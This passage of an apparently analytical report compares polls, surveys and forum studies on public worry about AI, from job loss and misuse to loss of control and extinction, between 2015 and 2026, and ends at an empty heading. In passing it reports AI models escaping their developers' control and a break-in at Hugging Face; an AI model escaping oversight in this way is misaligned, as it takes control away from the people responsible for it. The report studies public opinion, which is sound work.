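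The wording probably explains part of the difference. In 2021 Pew asked people about their own concerns over AI in daily life, which invites answers about their jobs and data, whereas in 2025 it asked about risks "for society", which invites answers about what is happening to people in general. There is also a composition effect, like the one in the forums. The respondents represented 37 per cent of adults in 2021 and 57 per cent in 2025, so the later reasons include those of many people whom Pew might not have asked in 2021.

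Even so, one change in the answers is hard to explain by wording alone. In 2021 some people feared that machines would surpass humans at human tasks, but by 2025 the most common complaint was that humans were getting worse at those tasks themselves. This harm is gradual and does not depend on further advances in AI. Pew's examples are laziness and less creative or critical thinking, and a schoolteacher wrote that children need to struggle in order to learn.

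Answers to other questions in the same survey suggest that the worry is widespread. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53 per cent of adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and only 16 per cent expected an improvement. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than those aged 65 and over (61 compared with 42 per cent). If Pew asked these questions before the open one, however, they may have prompted respondents to mention this worry.

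The 17 per cent in Pew's control category can't be read as a count of people who expect a machine to resist its operators. Some may have meant that, but the man in his sixties whom Pew quotes under that heading thought society would be too slow to regulate AI and deal with the upheaval. He could have written the same about social media or a new drug.

### What a list of risks adds

British respondents chose job losses most often when asked to pick AI's greatest risks from a list that included them. In the UK government's August 2023 tracker survey, people could choose up to three risks. According to *Public attitudes to data and AI*, published by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 45 per cent chose lost jobs, 35 per cent the loss of human creativity and problem-solving, and 34 per cent the loss of control over AI.

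The figure for loss of control is twice the share of Pew's respondents who raised it themselves, even though Pew asked only people who already saw high risks. Offering a list isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because the countries, dates and questions also differ. But the direction of the difference is consistent with the two British extinction surveys, in which people also chose AI about twice as often when it was on a list.

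CDEI counted both loss of control and the use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism as existential risks. The second answer, which 23 per cent chose, is human misuse in the terms used for the forums. Most cybercrime doesn't threaten humanity's survival, so including that answer would make a total for "existential" worries much too high.

How often people mention surveillance depends even more on the subject of the question. It seldom stands out in the British answers about AI, but when CDEI asked about the risks of *data* use in the same survey, 37 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women chose it from the list. Americans who named privacy in 2021 may have thought of AI mainly as something that companies used on their data. People who have spent two years asking a chatbot for help with their emails could see AI differently and so have different complaints.

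Social media posts offer a rough check on what people raise when no pollster is asking. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker survey report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a review of such posts. News organisations' accounts often gave sensational warnings about loss of control or a threat to humanity. Posts more broadly dealt with surveillance, misinformation, faked media, cyberattacks and the fear that Britain lacked the infrastructure to benefit from AI. The report gives no counts for these subjects.

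### One word for how people feel

Unlike the Observatory's series, the British tracker includes an open question that researchers asked both before and after ChatGPT's release. They asked people who had heard of AI to type the one word that best represented how they felt about it. Between 3,100 and 3,500 people gave a usable answer each time. The two reports give the number of people who chose each word, and the table shows these counts as shares.

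| Word | June–July 2022 | August 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scary | 9.3% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Worry or worried | 5.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Robot | 7.3% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Before ChatGPT, "scary" was already the most common word and "robot" was second. A year later, "robot" had dropped to fifth. The rise in fear is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, and it continued after the first year of chatbots.

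The share of people who wrote "good" also rose, from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 3.6 per cent in 2024, while "unsure" became less common. Some previously undecided people may have formed an opinion, positive or negative, though different people answered each time.

In 2023, "scary" was a frequent answer even among people who expected AI to have a positive effect on society, with 53 mentions, ahead of "interest" with 42 and "excited" with 31. Among those who expected a negative effect, 140 people wrote "scary", more than twice as many as chose any other word. Respondents weren't asked what scared them, so someone afraid of losing a job and someone afraid of extinction could give the same answer, without explaining how they think AI would cause harm.

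DSIT suggests that the decline of "robot" may show people moving from a sensational idea of AI to a more realistic one as they got used to chatbots. That is possible, but "robot" was an odd answer to a question about feelings. People who had no particular feeling about AI in 2022 may have typed the first thing that came to mind, and by 2024 had a feeling to report. The American metaphors fit this explanation, because when researchers asked what AI was like, comparisons to a robot became more common between May 2023 and August 2024.

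## Polls on worry about AI and the chance of extinction

Pollsters have repeated a few direct questions about AI since well before ChatGPT's release. These questions can't show what was already on people's minds, but if their wording nudges people towards worry, it should do so about as much each time, so a change in the answers is still informative.

### Before and after the release

The Monmouth University Poll asked Americans in April 2015 how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". When it asked again in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, the share who were very or somewhat worried had risen from 44 to 55 per cent. Most of that increase was in the share who were very worried, which rose from 16 to 25 per cent. The share who were not at all worried fell from 27 to 16 per cent. The 2023 poll surveyed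 only 805 people and had a margin of error of 5.7 points, but a rise of 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. In both years about four in ten people expected AI to do more harm than good, close to the 39 per cent in a 1987 survey by another company. Just over seven in ten thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Americans had apparently become more worried about human survival without thinking any worse of AI in general.

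Some of the rise between 2015 and 2023 may have come before ChatGPT. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since people who have just spent several minutes on what could go wrong with AI may be more likely to say they are worried. Before asking the question about the human race in 2023, interviewers asked whether students would cheat with ChatGPT, whether AI-written news would be a bad thing and whether a federal agency should regulate AI as it regulates drugs. Monmouth gives no 2015 results for these earlier questions, so they were probably new.

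A British series has a baseline much closer to ChatGPT's release. According to YouGov (2023), the share of Britons who picked AI or robots as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 5 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023. No other cause on the list gained ground in the roughly 15 months between the last two polls. Because the share had barely changed in the previous six years, the jump almost certainly reflects something that happened in those 15 months. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out in that period, so the series can't show which of them mattered.

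Britons had become more likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but they were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, and only about one in ten did. Even so, the share who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023.

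The third comparison comes from a survey about whether AI could have feelings, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues questioned about 1,200 Americans in late 2021 and a similar number of different people in April and May 2023. They asked both samples whether robots and AIs may be harmful to three groups.

| AI may be harmful to … | Late 2021 | April–May 2023 |
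|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

All three rises are statistically significant. The share expecting harm to themselves rose most, by 8 points, though more people still expected harm to future generations. "May be harmful" is a weak claim that someone who expects only more spam could agree with. The 2021 survey had no question on extinction, so it can't confirm what Monmouth and YouGov found. But most Americans evidently thought AI could hurt people a year before ChatGPT was released.

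### Worry fell before it rose

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might end the human race. This series starts after ChatGPT's release but has more data points than the others. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| When | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

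The first poll is the most precise, because YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults. In November YouGov surveyed 1,989, and the 3-point fall between the two polls could be chance. The rise in the share who were not at all concerned, from 17 to 23 per cent, is clearer. The fall from 46 to 37 per cent over two years is too large to dismiss.

The rebound is less certain. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only slightly smaller than the measured rise of 6 points.

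The first and last rows of the table show similar levels of concern, with a dip between them. During the dip, the share of people who named AI as an extinction threat without prompting kept growing. Both trends can be true, since AI may come to mind for more people while fewer of those asked about it say they are concerned.

Concern about extinction rose again along with other concerns about AI. According to YouGov (2025), the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and the share who were very concerned about people's dependence on technology rose from 45 to 50 per cent. Only 16 per cent were very concerned about the end of the human race.

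Worry about work didn't follow the same trend. The share of workers concerned about losing their job or some hours stayed at about 35 per cent from July 2023 to June 2025. The share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent.

Gallup's yearly surveys with Bentley University also show a dip in negative views of AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent the year before. Gallup (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country similarly fell from 75 to 73 per cent in 2025, then rose to 79 per cent. A researcher with data from only 2023 and 2025 might have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI.

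### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share who were concerned that year at 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives. In September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. Because the conservative figure barely changed, any rise in the national figure since 2023 must have come from liberals and moderates.

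Other polls suggest that Democrats became more wary of AI than Republicans only recently. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans. In a poll conducted on 18–21 September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

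The gap between the parties varies by question, at 24 points for "very serious" risks and 17 for the end of humanity. It was only 7 points in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites those figures as evidence that concern isn't confined to one party. That is correct, but respondents could balance concern against excitement, so the question is a weak test of how seriously each party takes the worst outcomes.

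In Gallup's 2026 survey, Republicans trusted how businesses use AI more than any other political group did, but their trust had also fallen the most in a year, from 41 to 35 per cent.

The composition effect applies here too. YouGov asked different people each time, and those who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not all the people who did so in 2023. If Americans who distrust big technology companies have become more likely to call themselves liberal, liberals' average concern would rise without anyone becoming more afraid of AI. This could account for a little of the 19-point rise in three years, but could hardly explain all of it.

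The party pattern was different when Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 6 per cent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3 per cent of Democrats. Far fewer Republicans than Democrats chose climate change, so more of them chose something else, as may have happened with Reform UK voters in Britain.

### What people mean by "concerned"

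Rethink Priorities thought that YouGov's question about concern was ambiguous. People might base their answers on how likely they think the end of the human race is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these. For instance, someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent might answer "very concerned" because everybody would die, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent might answer "not very concerned" because they feel nothing can be done.

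To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry and about likelihood in different questions. It recruited through Prolific and kept 2,444 respondents who passed its attention checks. To allow for how untypical Prolific's users are, the researchers used a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. They first built a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. The model then predicted an answer for every combination of these, such as a retired graduate in a Republican state, and the researchers combined the predictions according to how many such people live in the United States:

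national estimate = Σ (group's share of the population × predicted answer for the group)

The method corrects for having too many young graduates in the sample, but not for differences between young graduates who use Prolific and those who don't.

An estimated 9 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent thought so within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". In daily life, 72 per cent worried a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot.

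YouGov had found in the same month that 46 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race. If both polls were roughly right, more than half of those concerned did not think extinction even moderately likely within 50 years, so the 46 per cent can't be read as the share who expected it. People can consistently worry about extinction while thinking it unlikely. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and many people would worry about a much smaller risk to their own children.

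Worry about AI and belief that it could cause extinction may change with age in opposite directions. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, worry about the human race rose with age, from 46 per cent of people under 35 to 61 per cent of those aged 55 and over. In the Rethink Priorities poll three months later, older people were less likely to think that AI could cause extinction at all. The polls used different samples and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would be unlikely if both answers reflected a single fear of extinction.

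Rethink Priorities also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to daily worry than expecting extinction was. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, and may also think they can do something about job loss. They offer another explanation that is quite plausible, which is that a question about harm in general covers every complaint a person might have, so it is bound to predict worry better than a question about one of them.

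In a Rutgers poll in August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and 30 per cent said they were angry about it, up from 19 per cent in late 2024. Among people who used AI every day, 48 per cent were worried, so regular use had not reassured them much.

### Likely, but not important

In a more recent poll, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said at the turn of June that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues.

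Voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were almost no more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is about one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else (4 out of the remaining 73 per cent). Given rounding, the two rates could be the same.

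The magazine's data director, Lakshya Jain, argued that danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly, as it did after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The title's "don't care" overstates the evidence. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put prices first while also caring about extinction. People may also leave out an issue on which they see no difference between the candidates.

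Still, it seems unlikely that a quarter of voters expected the end of humanity in the way they might expect a recession. Many had probably never considered the question before they were asked, and chose an answer that sounded reasonable. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions", and was already doing qualitative research on how people thought about AI.

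The Argument's poll finished before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of that September, so it can't show how voters responded to either.

### How the answer options change the result

Estimates of how many people think extinction likely vary by a factor of five.

| Poll | Time limit | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9% |
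| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | None | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July 2023 | None | Agree that AI is likely to cause extinction | 48% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | None | Likely | 27% |

The first four polls took place within about three months, so real changes in opinion can't explain much of the difference between them. Time limits in the questions explain some of it. A person who thinks AI will wipe out humanity in the year 2400 counts towards YouGov's 44 per cent but towards neither of Rethink Priorities' figures. The answer labels also differ, and people who would hesitate to choose "moderately likely" could easily choose "somewhat likely".

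Anthis and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements, a format that tends to draw agreement from those with no firm view. In their survey, 47.9 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause extinction, and 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one person in 20 agreed with both statements. Someone could believe both, for example by expecting a person to use a perfectly obedient AI to make a plague, but some of these respondents probably had no firm view and simply agreed with what they were shown.

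Anthis and colleagues also repeated YouGov's question about concern, with the same answer options, and got 51.5 per cent instead of 46. Their respondents came from other panels and were taking a survey with many questions about machines that can suffer. Even identical wording doesn't guarantee comparable results. For the same reason, the difference between their 48 per cent in 2023 and The Argument's 27 per cent in 2026 may not reflect a sharp fall in belief.

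These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 22 per cent of people think extinction moderately likely, it doesn't follow that the public puts the chance of extinction at 22 per cent. Asking people for a number avoids this confusion, but the answer format affects the number they give. If the options run from 0–10 per cent to 90–100 per cent, someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to choose the lowest range. A researcher who counts every answer in that range as 5 per cent will make this person's estimate 50,000 times too high. When people can write in any number, they often write "50 per cent" to mean that they have no idea.

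Rethink Priorities used boxes of this kind for a related question, which asked people to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. It was meant to detect views that people might be embarrassed to admit but would honestly report as other people's. Most (64 per cent) guessed between 0 and 20 per cent. The researchers estimated a more exact figure by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This gave a median guess of 13 per cent and an average of 18 per cent, which was higher because a minority of guesses were very high. Both are above the 9 per cent who expressed the view themselves. Some people may have been shy about their fears, or they may have been bad at guessing what others think.

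The largest effect of wording in these polls was on whether people expected AI to do more good than harm. In January 2023 Monmouth found that 9 per cent of Americans did, while Rethink Priorities found 48 per cent in April. Monmouth offered three answers, and 46 per cent chose the middle one, "about equal amounts of harm and good". Rethink Priorities offered more gradations on either side of the middle, and only 19 per cent were neutral. Its researchers had expected the extra options to increase neutrality, if anything, and weren't sure what had caused the difference. They noted that Monmouth had introduced AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may make people think of a hostile machine.

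How respondents are recruited can also affect a poll's results. The YouGov series, the survey by Anthis and colleagues and the Rethink Priorities poll used panels that people can sign up for, whereas Monmouth called a random sample of phone numbers. Roser left sign-up panels out of a comparison of polls on AI because they can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew got 3 per cent when it put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

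Careless answers inflate rare opinions most. If one respondent in ten clicks "yes" or "no" at random, a view that 5 per cent really hold will appear to have 9.5 per cent support, but a view that half hold will still appear to have 50 per cent. The estimate that 9 per cent think extinction moderately likely within a decade is therefore more vulnerable to this error than the estimate that 46 per cent are concerned, though Rethink Priorities' attention checks should have removed some careless respondents. If the share of careless respondents stayed the same between polls, it would distort the trend less than the individual estimates.

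### The warnings of September 2026

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, said AI was entering a frightening phase that people might not control. Days later, on the night of 8–9 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

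Coxon wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which had 24 million views by the following day.

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time senior people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very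 near term".

The Pentagon rejected the warning and scientists disagreed about it (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that within a week the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and public attention to AI risk had surged. Their article appeared in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement and has an interest in such attention, but the number of people who saw Coxon's post supports their claim of a surge.

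### The polls that followed

Pollsters published new figures within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. The word "terrified" comes from the headline, and people can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it.

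Also on 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

The highest figure, 73 per cent, came at the end of the month. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The total is far above the 43 per cent in YouGov's June 2025 poll, but the questions are very different. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI will end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat, which a person can believe in while expecting humanity to survive.

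Monmouth's 55 per cent from January 2023 is a fairer comparison. Both pollsters interviewed random samples by telephone, asked about a threat to human existence that might arise one day, and offered four levels of answer. The 18-point difference probably includes a real rise in worry, although "concerned" is a milder word than "worried" and may have led more people to choose it.

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, even though the break-ins and warnings had mostly been about AI systems that escape control. This doesn't conflict with the CBS result, since someone can worry about AI acting on its own and still consider people the greater danger.

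Opinion of AI's everyday effects barely changed. In late September, 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55 per cent in March. If the warnings did make people more afraid for humanity, they still didn't expect AI to do more harm in their own lives. Monmouth had found a similar difference between the two worries from 2015 to 2023.

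In November, Roser published a comparison of five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples, to test whether the negative mood depends on the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, in effect "equally concerned and excited", 37 per cent chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent were more excited. Quinnipiac's March question had no middle answer, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. The different wording therefore almost quadrupled the positive share, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Pew's ratio of negative to positive answers was more than five to one, up from about two to one when it first asked in November 2021. Pew introduced the subject slightly differently then, as "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may account for some of the change.

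More Americans also seem to want AI to slow down, although the figures come from different polls. In the summer of 2023, 48.9 per cent told Anthis and colleagues that AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the figure was 64 per cent in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

These results don't hold worldwide. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry growing in the week of the September warnings. But in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

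## How lay people think AI would go wrong: the cases compared

Most polls measure how many people worry about AI but not how those people expect it to cause harm. Forum threads, reader comments and open-ended survey answers give more detail. The table compares the main cases using the six accounts of failure. Its row on New York Times readers relies on *gabrielrecc's shortform*, in which gabrielrecc had Claude Fable sort the comments on Soares's essay.

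| Case | Dates | Covers before and after ChatGPT? | Accounts of failure that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fearing AI*, a Physics Forums thread | 2022–2023 | Yes | Five from the start; learned misbehaviour clearly only in 2023 |
| Yang and colleagues: 26 AI subreddits | 2005–early 2023 | Barely | Gradual harm (lost work); others hidden behind topic names |
| *AI as a threat?*: forums for 72 occupations | 2009–2024 | Yes | Gradual harm (lost work) |
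| Fodor and Boncz: Reddit on AI and jobs | More than ten years | Yes | Gradual harm, in a milder form after 2022 |
| Qi and colleagues: Reddit comments | First six months after release | No | Not coded; consciousness and intelligence the largest topic |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues: 39 subreddits | November 2022–June 2025 | No | Mostly errors; malice rare |
| Dai and colleagues: r/ChatGPT | December 2022–November 2025 | No | Gradual harm (dependence), growing but minor |
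| Search of all Reddit | January–March 2026 | No | Gradual harm and reckless makers in the angriest posts |
| *From Paperclips to Bombs*: LessWrong | November 2021–November 2023 | Yes | AI itself as the danger; human misuse second but growing |
| gabrielrecc: New York Times readers | August 2026 | No | Reckless makers, then learned misbehaviour |
| Cheng and colleagues: metaphors for AI | May 2023–August 2024 | No | Seldom any; comparisons grew friendlier |
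| Pew Research Center: open answers | 2021 and 2025 | Yes, with different questions | Gradual harm; in 2025 also loss of control and human misuse |
| Existential Risk Observatory: causes of extinction | December 2022–2026 | No | None, because people only name a cause |
| Monmouth: worry about intelligent machines | 2015 and 2023 | Yes | None, because the question names the threat |

Six of the 14 cases cover both periods, but only the Physics Forums thread is a discussion in which lay people could give any of the six accounts of how AI would go wrong. Two of the others are about jobs, and LessWrong is a specialist forum. Pew changed its question, and Monmouth didn't ask what the machines would do.

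### Old accounts and newer complaints

The thread shows that most of the accounts were circulating before ChatGPT. It also contained a simpler idea that fits none of the six very well. One member in 2022 suspected that people who worry about robots "becoming self aware" really mean that robots might start pursuing their own Darwinian interests. This member thought an AI was much more likely to "start doing nonsensical weird things", as AlphaGo had in the one game it lost to Lee Sedol. After ChatGPT came out, anyone could watch an AI do something nonsensical, and errors became the most common reason for distrust in the study of 39 subreddits.

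The later evidence has more about companies, jobs, fakes and misuse. *Fearing AI* had mentioned all of these, but people now describe them as things that have happened to them. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) examined 8,263 posts, comments and replies about AI that appeared on r/antiwork, a forum for complaints about work, between June 2024 and March 2025. People there feared that AI would replace them, and also complained about having to correct its mistakes. Both can happen at once if a manager overrates AI, dismisses half a team and leaves the other half to correct its output.

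People's complaints about AI depend heavily on why they joined a forum. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), which covers education subreddits, the leading AI theme on r/AskProfessors was handling misconduct (22 per cent). On r/DentalSchool it was career anxiety (28 per cent), though that forum had only 72 posts about AI. The themes that attracted the most engagement also tended to be the most negative (correlation −0.72), so someone who reads only the busiest threads will get an overly negative impression.

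Part of the apparent shift towards present harms comes from where researchers looked. The fullest evidence from before ChatGPT is a thread that began with a question about sentient robots. Much of the later evidence comes from forums where people discuss their work, their students or a product they pay for.

### Extinction among the other worries

The angriest Reddit posts in early 2026 were about jobs, AI-generated content, cheating and particular companies. Existential alarm was the most upvoted theme in the comments on the New York Times report about the Hugging Face break-in that summer. These results are compatible, because upvotes can go to calm comments that a search for angry posts would miss. The Reddit sample also ended more than four months before OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped. Readers of an article about escaped models also have an obvious reason to discuss losing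 control.

Newspaper readers had responded to a similar fear earlier, however. *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers*, a LessWrong post apparently from March 2023, reproduces the most recommended comment under a New York Times article. The commenter had always beaten their daughter at a game, then suddenly began to lose every time. The commenter thought humanity was at the point just before that change, "confident and complacent", while building entities whose motives aren't human. At one count, the comment had 910 recommendations. The next two comments expressed resentment of AI's makers. One, with 877 recommendations, complained that the public had never asked for this technology, and the other, with 790, attacked the arrogance of Google's chief executive.

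According to the LessWrong post, Times comments on AI risk were otherwise either dismissive or generally anxious about technology. By August 2026, comments calling the threat overblown received hardly any of the upvotes under Soares's essay. Readers may have become less dismissive, but this compares one person's impression with a count under a single article. Some of the alarm in 2026 was rather passive. Seven comments, with 123 upvotes between them, came from people who were glad to be old, were quietly making preparations or expected nothing to change until disaster struck.

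### Sixteen concerns in order

*Study Report* (Travis M.) describes a survey by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and free tools on reasoning. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible harms, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The researchers compiled the list mainly by searching the internet for worries about AI, so it should cover much of what online communities discuss. The survey didn't use the six accounts, so the last column of the table matches each concern with the nearest one.

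| Rank | Concern | Nearest account of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Human misuse |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Human misuse |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Human misuse |
| 4 | Lost jobs | Gradual harm |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Human misuse or reckless makers |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Human misuse |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI | Gradual harm |
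| 8 | Ideological bias | Learned misbehaviour or human misuse |
| 9 | Plagiarism | Reckless makers |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Learned misbehaviour |
| 11 | Inequality | Gradual harm |
| 12 | Passing off AI's work as one's own | Human misuse |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Literal obedience |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Gradual harm |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Gradual harm |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | None |

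The top three concerns are all about human misuse. Their average scores were clearly above those for ranks 5 to 16, most of which were close together, so the exact order further down means little. Superintelligence ranked 13th, but its average was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", so its rank doesn't show that people dismissed it. Every other item except the suffering of AI systems also averaged above 2.

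The wording may have lowered superintelligence's rating, because its definition begins by calling it a "hypothetical scenario", while the definitions of misinformation and scams describe things that criminals and governments already do. As with YouGov's question about concern, a rating could also reflect how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be, or both. The survey also can't show how many people fear that an AI will become conscious and rebel, because its list mentions AI consciousness only as a reason to worry about the AI's own suffering.

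People who worried more about one harm tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of this may come from people who choose high numbers for everything. Still, these results don't support the idea that deepfakes and superintelligence worry different groups of people.

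Participants also worried more about society than about themselves. Fifty-five per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35 per cent about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves than for society.

### Asking how a catastrophe would happen

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of the public to explain in their own words how AI could cause a catastrophe, which is different from rating a list of harms. Quinnipiac came closest in its September 2026 poll, when it asked Americans whether the greater danger was humans using AI or AI agents acting on their own, and more chose humans using AI.

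Other surveys cover the outcome but little of how AI would cause it. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used one slider to rate the chance that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two, and another to rate how much impact extinction would have on society. Both sliders started at zero, which may have lowered their answers. Respondents could not indicate whether they expected extinction to come from a terrorist, an escaped machine or a war between states.

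A late 2025 poll, reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, had separate questions about losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. Sixty-three per cent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent that it would destroy humanity. So at least one in ten thought AI was likely to escape human control but not to destroy humanity. Neither question mentions consciousness or malice.

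*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked most directly how AI would go wrong, but it asked language models rather than lay people. It first asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The models then had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options: malicious use, a race to build AI, accidents and failings within organisations, and rogue AI. They chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of answers and malicious use in none.

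That is almost the reverse of what Quinnipiac's respondents chose. The models may simply reflect the specialist writing in their training data. Quinnipiac also asked a different question, about harm to humanity in general. Someone could reasonably think both that people using AI are more likely to do harm and that an uncontrolled AI is more likely to kill everyone. Pollsters could give the public the same four options, word for word, although "primary cause" fits awkwardly with a disaster in which companies race to release an AI that then goes rogue.

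Specialists' answers also depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked different participants different versions of a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 per cent for "future AI advances" as the cause and 10 per cent for humans' inability to control advanced AI, even though the first cause includes the second and so must be at least as likely. Naming a more specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as may have happened when YouGov asked the public about AI after asking about extinction from any cause.

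### What specialists expect

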